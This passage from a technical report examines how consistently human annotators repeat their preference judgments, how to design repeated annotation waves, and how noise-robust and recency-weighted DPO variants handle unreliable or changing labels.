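Strong preferences seem more stable than slight ones, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. But the 95% interval for the 15-point difference runs from about −7 to +37 points, so chance could explain it. The researchers treated the slight preferences as too inconsistent to use and tested their reward model only on the "much better" judgments. This makes the test less noisy, but it doesn't measure how well the model handles slight preferences, which are common in practice.

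### Repeated judgments in other language tasks

People repeat their judgments more closely when the question is mostly descriptive. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators compared pairs of model replies on a five-point scale, then rated some of the pairs again after a substantial delay, with the order reversed. Their ratings for form, meaning and overall judgment changed by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points. If every change was one point, between a fifth and a third of the ratings changed. If a developer turned such ratings into yes-or-no labels, fewer would change, except near the cut-off.

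Interpretive labels can be much less stable. Shvets measured the Sumerian expert's agreement with earlier readings, using the same correction for chance as the kidney study used for model stability. Agreement was 0.47 to 0.73 on where segments began but only 0.17 to 0.29 on what the segments did. Three families of language models repeated their own labels more closely, with agreement of 0.50 to 0.85. However, their runs took place almost at the same time, whereas the expert's readings were five weeks to ten months apart, which left time to reconsider the texts.

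A language model can rate more consistently than people without being more accurate. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), people scored the sections of 50 research papers twice, and a language model's repeated scores matched even more closely than theirs. The paper warns against treating this as evidence of accuracy. A model that always scored the introduction highest would be perfectly consistent even though it ignored what each paper contributed.

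Annotators can also agree with each other more than with their own earlier ratings. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes two annotators who rescored a set of texts for subjectivity. Their new scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.678) than either annotator's new scores did with their own first scores.

The choice of texts partly explains this. Many were texts on which the annotators had originally disagreed widely, in some cases by more than 50 points. Large disagreements are more likely when at least one score contains a large error, and a new score is unlikely to repeat that error, so we would expect the annotators to move closer together even if they took no more care the second time. They may also have developed a shared understanding of the scale.

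### Retest ceilings for predicted and simulated answers

Even a perfect model would mispredict some answers when people are inconsistent, so researchers compare a model's accuracy with how often people repeat their own answers. On the "much better" judgments, the reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 72.8% of choices. People repeated 73.9% of their own choices, so the model may seem to have almost no room for improvement.

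A model's accuracy can exceed retest agreement, because a retest compares two answers that both contain error, while a prediction has to match only one of them. If error alone explains why 26.1% of the strong preferences did not recur, the earlier formula gives an error rate of 15.4%. A model that always predicted the true preference would then match 84.6% of the answers. This ceiling is estimated from only 46 comparisons and could lie anywhere between about 74% and 93%.

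The same issue arises when language models simulate particular people. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) describes a project that built simulations of 1,052 Americans and scored their answers to General Social Survey questions against each person's test-retest consistency. Suppose Marta repeats 80% of her answers to two-option questions, and her simulation matches 72% of them. The simulation's score is 0.72/0.80, or 0.90. If her inconsistency is all error, a perfect simulation would match 88.7% of her answers and score 1.11. A score of 1 therefore doesn't mean that the simulation has captured everything stable about her.

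A separate test is whether simulated people repeat their own answers as often as real people do. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) divides the correlation between two independent answers from the same simulated person by the correlation between real people's answers in two waves. The waves were ten days apart in one survey and two years apart in the panel used for the General Social Survey.

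The paper points out that the human correlation is a lower bound on reliability, because some people will really have changed their minds. Suppose reliability is 0.80 and stability over two years is 0.75, so people's answers correlate at 0.60. If a simulation's answers correlate at 0.72, dividing by the human correlation gives a score of 1.20, and the simulation looks more consistent than real people. Dividing by human reliability gives 0.90, and it looks slightly less consistent. Over ten days, people's memory of their earlier answers could have the opposite effect, raising the human correlation above their reliability.

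*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compares simulated answers to 68 questions with a single human benchmark of 0.78, pooled from published retests. However, reliability varies considerably between questions, as the household panels showed for factual questions and self-assessments. The simulations' figure is also a rank correlation, which doesn't change when everyone's answers shift by the same amount, while the human figure is an intraclass correlation, some versions of which fall after such a shift. Retesting real people on the same 68 questions and using the same statistic for both would make the comparison fairer.

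## How to collect and use repeated feedback

A developer has to plan repeated questions before the first wave, because nobody can add a hidden repeat to a session that has ended. The plan below follows annotators such as Marta from January to July. Each part helps detect particular causes of changed answers, and the cause determines how the developer should use the answers in training.

### A three-wave plan

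In the core of the plan, annotators judge the same 12 pairs of replies in January, April and July. Eight pairs set safety against independence, with two each about driving, living alone, refusing an operation and managing money. Two are neutral, such as a pair about removing limescale from a kettle. In the last two, one reply is plainly wrong, so a careful reader should never choose it.

Every fixed pair appears twice in each session, hidden among about 30 new comparisons that the developer needs anyway. Jenke and King usually placed three other choices between the two showings, and using more or fewer made no material difference. Chatbot replies may be easier to remember than the candidates in their study, so showing each pair once in each half of the session is safer. After the July session, the developer can ask some annotators whether they recognised any pairs.

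Annotators also rate six single replies on a scale from 1 to 7. The developer saves the text of these replies in January and never regenerates it, since a model can change while its name stays the same. Three of the six concern neutral topics. In each wave, the six saved replies appear among replies from the newest model.

Each annotator sees the items in their own random order. Eckman and colleagues point out that this prevents any one order from affecting everybody's answers in the same way, though it does not remove order effects. Random ordering conflicts with active learning, in which an algorithm picks the next item by how much it would teach the model, so a developer who uses active learning should keep the fixed pairs outside it.

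In April and July, a fresh group from the same population judges the same material for the first time.

| Part of the plan | What it helps to detect |
|---|---|
| Two showings in one session | Response error |
| A third wave | Whether a shift lasts or was temporary |
| Related pairs on several topics | Whether a change is broad, or limited to one case or one new fact |
| Random order and swapped sides | Fatigue, effects of the previous item, and a habit of clicking on one side |
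| Frozen replies, rated singly | Stricter use of the scale and rising standards |
| Fresh annotators beside the returning panel | Effects of taking part in the panel, as opposed to change in the population |
| Plainly wrong replies and a record of time spent | Carelessness |
| A closing question about what "helpful" meant | A changed reading of the instructions |

To detect a lasting habit, such as picking the longer reply, the developer can add a few pairs and show a random half of the annotators a padded version of the shorter reply.

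### How many annotators the plan needs

The most demanding comparison is between two flip rates. In the earlier example, 20% of answers flipped between January and April. Passing moods would again produce 20% between January and July, while durable change would produce 25%. Suppose the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference if it is real, and at most a 5% chance of finding a difference if there is none. These requirements correspond to 0.84 and 1.96 standard errors, so the number of independent repeats needed for each rate is

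$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2-p_1)^2} = \frac{7.85\times(0.16+0.1875)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}090.$$

If the rates were 20% and 22.5%, each would need about 4,200 repeats.

Repeats are independent only if they come from different people. An annotator who flips on one pair is more likely to flip on another, so eight repeats from Marta contain less information than one repeat from each of eight people. If each annotator supplies $m$ repeats, and $\kappa$ is the correlation between two flips by the same person, the number needed becomes

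$$n_{\text{clustered}} = n\,[\,1+(m-1)\,\kappa\,].$$

The developer can estimate $\kappa$ from a small pilot. A value of 0.1 would mean that personal flip rates vary around 20% with a standard deviation of about 13 points. The requirement for each rate is then:

| Repeated pairs per annotator | Repeats needed | Annotators needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,090 | 1,090 |
| 4 | 1,420 | 355 |
| 8 | 1,850 | 232 |
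| 16 | 2,730 | 170 |

Giving each annotator more pairs helps less and less. Even with hundreds of pairs per annotator, the developer would need about 110 annotators. Extra annotators can't make up for a narrow choice of pairs. If all eight value pairs involve old people, the result may not hold for pairs about teenagers who want to make their own decisions.

The same annotators supply both flip rates in this plan, which reduces the number needed. Both rates use the January answer, so a person can flip in only one of the two comparisons if their April and July answers differ, which happens in 20% of cases when changes are durable. This lowers the basic requirement from 1,090 to about 620, so 232 annotators leave some margin.

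Dropout, by contrast, increases the number of people the developer needs to recruit. If only 29% remained, as in Keswani and colleagues' study, the developer would have to start with about 810 people to end with 232.

The fixed pairs and frozen replies require 30 judgments per session, which take about half an hour at a minute each. At the \$12 an hour that Keswani and colleagues paid, each session would cost \$6. Three waves from 232 people would cost about \$4,200. If the other 578 people all left after the first wave, their sessions would add \$3,500, and fresh groups of 232 in April and July would add \$2,800. The total is about \$10,400, before platform fees and staff time. Expert annotators would cost much more.

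Paying \$10 to everyone who finishes all three waves would cost \$2,300. If the bonus raised completion to 60%, the developer could start with fewer than 400 people and save about \$2,500, which would roughly cover the bonus. Lower dropout would also make the results less biased.

### Matching the response to the cause

For answers that vary at random, Keswani and colleagues suggest noise-robust training instead of the extra weight on recent answers that suits legitimate change. They add that either choice depends on knowing why the answers changed. The plan's results suggest these responses:

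| What the developer sees | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| As many flips within sessions as between waves | Random error | Average several answers, or use noise-robust training |
| Many answers shift together in one wave, then go back | Temporary shift | Average across waves |
| New answers persist and extend to related pairs | Durable change | Give recent data more weight |
| Annotators explain "helpful" differently from before | Changed reading | Revise the instructions |
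| Returning annotators give the same answers, but the pool's average moves | Changed pool | Reweight the annotators |
| Ratings of frozen neutral replies fall | Stricter scale | Subtract the shift, or rely on pairwise comparisons |
| The signs conflict, or there are too few answers | Unclear | Ask for reasons before changing the training |

When the instructions are the problem, Eckman and colleagues recommend testing new wording on a small group first and putting definitions in the question itself, because people often ignore links to them. In the wave that introduces the new wording, a random half of the annotators should still get the old wording. The developer can then compare the two halves to see how much the wording alone changes the answers, and so decide whether old and new labels can go into the same training set.

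Reweighting restores the original mix of annotators. In the earlier example, the pool went from 60 strict and 40 lenient annotators in January to 40 strict and 60 lenient ones in July, and the average rating rose from 4.8 to 5.2. Giving each strict annotator in July a weight of 1.5 and each lenient one a weight of 2/3 returns the average to 4.8. Eckman and colleagues warn that such weights work only if the developer has recorded the characteristics that affect both who takes part and how they answer. For training, the weighted mix should match the chatbot's users rather than the January pool.

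Even with clear evidence of lasting change, the developer has to decide whether the new preference should count, since it could be a taste for flattery.

### Noise-robust training

The main noise-robust and recency-weighted methods modify direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO gives each reply a score of $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the reply's probability under the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under the starting model, and $\beta$ is a constant. If $h$ is the chosen reply's score minus the rejected reply's, the penalty for each comparison is $\ell(h) = -\log\sigma(h)$, the same penalty used to train a reward model.

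Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every recorded choice has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of being the reverse of the true preference. They replace the usual penalty with

$$\hat\ell(h) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(h)-\varepsilon\,\ell(-h)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

The second term subtracts the average effect of reversed labels. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and the model gives the truly better reply a lead of 3. The ordinary penalty for a correct label is then 0.05. The new penalty is −0.95 when the label is right and 4.05 when it is reversed. Since 80% of labels are right, the new penalty averages 0.8 × (−0.95) + 0.2 × 4.05 = 0.05, the same as the ordinary penalty if every label were right.

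Ray Chowdhury and colleagues estimate that, at an error rate of $\varepsilon$, the correction needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many comparisons as DPO needs with clean labels. That is 2.8 times as many with 20% errors and 25 times as many with 40%. In one test, they trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews after reversing 40% of the labels at random. With the correction, the model scored 0.99 for positive sentiment, as good as training on clean labels, while ordinary DPO scored 0.88. But they had kept only pairs with a clear difference in quality, so the test included few close comparisons.

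To use the formula, the developer has to choose $\varepsilon$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests that values from 0.05 to 0.2 cover most real annotation, while *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a range of 20% to 40% for noisy pairs. Hidden repeats let the developer measure the error rate instead. By the formula derived earlier, a flip rate of 23% within a session implies an error rate of about 13%. Entering 0.23 for $\varepsilon$ would overcorrect. If 73% of labels favour reply A, the model would learn a 93% preference for A instead of 81%.

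It is usually better to repeat a small set of pairs to measure error, and use the remaining judgments on new pairs, than to ask about every pair several times. With 13% errors, single labels require 1.8 times as many judgments as clean labels would. Taking the majority of three independent answers lowers the error rate to 4.6%, but each pair then needs three judgments, so the total rises to 3.6 times as many as clean labels would require.

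**Errors that depend on the pair.** Errors are more common on some pairs than on others. In Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, each comparison therefore gets its own error probability $\varepsilon_x$, which a second, small model estimates from features such as the length of the replies. The penalty becomes

$$-\log\left[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,\sigma(h)+\varepsilon_x\,\sigma(-h)\right].$$

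They trained a small model, Pythia-1B, on data in which they had reversed 40% of the labels. It picked the better reply in 71% of clean test pairs, compared with 52% when trained with DPO and 48% with Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' method.

This result probably overstates how well the method works. The researchers reversed labels using the same kind of formula that their model fits, and real annotators may err in other ways. With no added reversals, accuracy was still higher than DPO's (73% against 68%), but the trained model's own replies were no better. A developer with repeated pairs could check whether the estimated error probabilities match how often people contradict themselves.

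**Errors of unknown frequency.** Wang and colleagues use a single error rate and the penalty

$$-\log\frac{e^{h}+a}{e^{h}+1}, \qquad a=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

Apart from a constant, this is Xu and colleagues' penalty with the same $\varepsilon$ for every pair. When the model gives a label a very low probability, the penalty barely moves the model towards that label, so probable mistakes have little influence. On a dialogue dataset with no deliberately reversed labels, replies from a model trained with this penalty beat the starting model's 90.8% of the time, compared with 85.4% for DPO and 88.0% for Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' method.

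Wang and colleagues prove that the method still finds the right solution if the developer sets $\varepsilon$ too high. But the proof assumes that one reply in each pair is certainly better and that every contrary label is an error. Suppose 73 of 100 annotators sincerely prefer reply A, 27 sincerely prefer B, and nobody makes a mistake. If the developer sets $\varepsilon$ at 0.3, the method treats all 27 as errors and learns that A is certainly better. An overestimate can therefore erase a minority's values when a pair has no right answer.

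### Recency-weighted training

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, let people's scores for replies change over time. They keep the ordinary DPO penalty but multiply it by a weight that shrinks with the age of the comparison:

$$\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\ell(h_i).$$

Here $T$ is the present, $t_i$ is when the annotator made comparison $i$, and $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With weekly steps and a $\gamma$ of 0.95, last week's comparison has a weight of 1, a comparison from about three months earlier has a weight of 0.5, and one from a year earlier has a weight of 0.07.

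The experiments used only simulated changes of preference. In one experiment, one reward model labelled the earlier data and another labelled the later data. When the switch came late and affected most pairs, ordinary DPO learned the old preference, and the recency-weighted method was as much as 20% more accurate. In another experiment, the labels moved gradually from American to German, Japanese or Brazilian opinions. The weighted method stayed above 60% accuracy, while DPO reached about 55%. Stating the date in the prompt, so that the model could learn the trend itself, made no meaningful difference.

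Later methods are designed to keep more of the old data. *Flow-Corrected Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Contextual Bandits* (2026) estimates the trend and adjusts old observations to the present. If ratings of blunt replies have been falling by 0.1 points a month, a rating of 5 from six months ago counts as 4.4. *PEARL* (2026) is designed for cases where only some users change. In a simulation where 75% of users changed quickly and then settled, it finished 3.6 points ahead of a simpler method. Both still need a way to tell change from error, because adjusting old data by a trend fitted to random answers would make the data worse.

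The weight old answers should get also depends on what the model is for. If equal numbers of annotators switch in each direction, a chatbot that treats everyone the same can keep using old answers at full weight, but one that adapts to each person should give them less. For a personalized model, a rough guide is to set $\gamma$ to $1-2c$ per interval, where $c$ is the rate of durable change estimated from three waves. If 3.3% of annotators change durably every three months, $\gamma$ is 0.93 per interval, and a year-old answer keeps about three quarters of its weight.

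### What happens when the developer picks the wrong method

Consider two pairs of replies, each with ten new labels a week for 100 weeks. For the first pair, each label has a 53% chance of favouring A, and nothing changes. For the second, everyone prefers A for 80 weeks and B for the last 20, and nobody makes a mistake. A model that fits the labels exactly would learn the following:

| Training method | Steady 53% for A: chance that the model ends up preferring B | Real switch to B: learned preference for B |
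|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 3% | 20% |
| Noise-robust, $\varepsilon$ = 0.2 | 3% | 0% |
| Recency-weighted, $\gamma$ = 0.95 | 12% | 65% |

The noise-robust method does worse than ordinary DPO because it treats the real switch as errors and removes what little influence the new answers had. A developer could easily mistake the switch for errors too, since a fifth of the labels contradict the rest, which looks like a 20% error rate.

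The recency-weighted method has the opposite problem. For the pair whose support never changes, 1,000 recency-weighted labels carry about as much information as 385 equally weighted ones, so the less popular reply is more likely to come out ahead by chance. Son and colleagues found no loss of accuracy when preferences stayed the same, but their labels came from reward models rather than from people who contradict themselves.

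*MEMOIR* (2026), a study of product recommendations, uses a model that assumes a person's tastes move in a consistent direction. The paper hypothesizes that this assumption may be useless or harmful for people whose tastes go back and forth. One of its measures of changing taste is how much a user's average rating varies between periods, which random error would also increase.

When both problems are present, the developer can combine the methods by weighting the noise-robust penalty $\hat\ell(h_i)$ by $\gamma^{T-t_i-1}$. The developer should set $\varepsilon$ from hidden repeats within sessions and $\gamma$ from the third and later waves. If the developer tunes both on data with no repeats, a recent change in values and a run of errors can look the same.

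### Filtering annotators or modelling their errors

A simpler remedy for unreliable answers is to drop the people who give them. Jenke and King recommend filtering by preoccupation and time on task, partly because only 6.2% of people changed their answer to the preoccupation question within a survey. But they warn that the results then describe only those who remain. In their data, the youngest people flipped 11 percentage points more often than the oldest and were also more preoccupied, so such a filter would leave an older group of annotators. It could also reverse some majority labels, as Ghafouri and colleagues' analysis of harm ratings suggested.

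Modelling each annotator's error rate keeps everyone's answers in the data, including information that filtering out less careful annotators would discard. By the same formula as before, an answer from someone with error rate $e$ carries information in proportion to $(1-2e)^2$, which is 0.81 for a 5% error rate and 0.25 for a 25% error rate. An answer from the less careful annotator therefore carries about a third as much information as one from the careful annotator.

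Personal error rates are hard to measure. Three sessions that each repeat eight value pairs give 24 within-session repeats per person, so an individual flip rate of 20% has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. An extreme result is therefore partly luck, and the model should pull it towards the group's average. If personal rates vary around 20% with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, someone who flipped 40% of the time probably has a true rate of about 35%.

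Ambivalence can also be modelled as carelessness. If Marta often changes her answer because she cares about both safety and independence, giving her answers a low weight would underrepresent people who are torn. The developer can avoid this by estimating carelessness from comparisons with neutral or plainly wrong replies, where values hardly matter, and applying that estimate to the value pairs. It is best to filter out only people who repeatedly choose the plainly wrong reply or answer faster than anyone could read.

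### Asking for reasons

Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone, even over several sessions, rarely show why a particular person changed. They call for methods that also collect people's reasons. But Eckman and colleagues report that people who see their answer from an earlier wave tend to say that it still applies. Marta should therefore judge the pair in July without being reminded of her January answer. After she has judged it, the developer should show her both answers and ask why they differ.

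Reasons for changed answers are easier to count if the rater chooses from a short list: a slip, a different reading of the question, a new fact, a change in what matters to her, or a close call. She should also be able to explain in her own words. Asking about 20 changed answers per topic may be enough to reveal a common misunderstanding, but not to estimate precisely how common it is.

People can invent reasons for a choice they made by accident. The developer should therefore also ask about some answers that stayed the same and a few that changed within a single session. If Marta says her values changed between 10:00 and 10:30, the developer should put less trust in her explanations of changes over three months. Her reasons should also predict changes in her other answers. If she says independence now matters more to her, her answers about living alone and refusing an operation should have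 shifted toward independence too.

Explaining an answer may make annotators think harder next time. If another wave will follow, the developer should ask only a random half of them for reasons, then compare the two halves' answers in the next wave.

### Letting people reconsider

Researchers can also give people a chance to resolve their own contradictions. *Fallible but improvable*, a 2026 conference paper, reports two exploratory studies, with 148 and 451 people, and a main experiment with 1,313. In the main experiment, participants judged five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale, then judged them all again. The inconsistency score is the sum of the differences within the five pairs and ranges from 0 to 25.

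| How people judged the cases the second time | Average score before | Average score after | Average reduction per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 5.11 | 3.68 | 23% |
| Both cases of a pair on one screen | 5.10 | 2.98 | 38% |
| On one screen, after seeing their first answers and assessing whether these were consistent | 5.26 | 2.82 | 48% |

Showing both cases together reduced inconsistency significantly more than showing them separately. Also asking explicitly about consistency reduced inconsistency further, but this additional reduction could be due to chance. Of the 4,046 pairs of answers that were inconsistent in the first round, 46% became fully consistent, 17% became less inconsistent, 30% stayed the same, and 7% became more inconsistent. Recognising an inconsistency made people more likely to reduce it, but some people left inconsistencies they had recognised, and others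 reduced ones they had not openly recognised.

Some of these inconsistent pairs would have improved by chance, because a large error in the first answer is unlikely to recur. This effect doesn't explain the fall in the overall score, which also counts pairs that were consistent at first. The experiment did not test whether the new answers lasted, since both rounds were in one short online session.

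It is also unclear whether reconsideration reveals a preference people already had or creates a new one. Suppose Marta wants to report the old man who won't stop driving but not an old woman in the same situation. When she sees the cases together, she decides to report neither. Perhaps she always thought men and women should be treated alike, and seeing the cases together helped her apply that view. This interpretation fits the experiment's finding that many people became more consistent without being told to.

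But a belief in equal treatment doesn't determine whether Marta should report both drivers or neither, and she may have decided that on the spot. The results also depended on how the researchers displayed the cases, which is hard to explain if people were reporting answers they already had. Seeing two cases on one screen may even lead people to think they should treat them alike.

Researchers could test this in a further experiment by randomly varying which case people see first, then letting them reconsider both. If people reach the same final answer whichever case came first, they probably already had a view. If they adjust the second answer to match the first, the order has helped to create the result. Asking about a related case three months later would show whether the view lasts, although a newly formed preference can last too.

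A developer can use reconsidered answers without settling the question. If the aim is to follow what people think after reflection, a view that Marta formed by comparing cases may be a better guide than her first reaction, even if she didn't hold it before. But the developer should store both answers and calculate flip rates only from the first ones. Otherwise the reconsidered answers would make annotators look more reliable than they are when they judge each pair only once, as they do for most training data.
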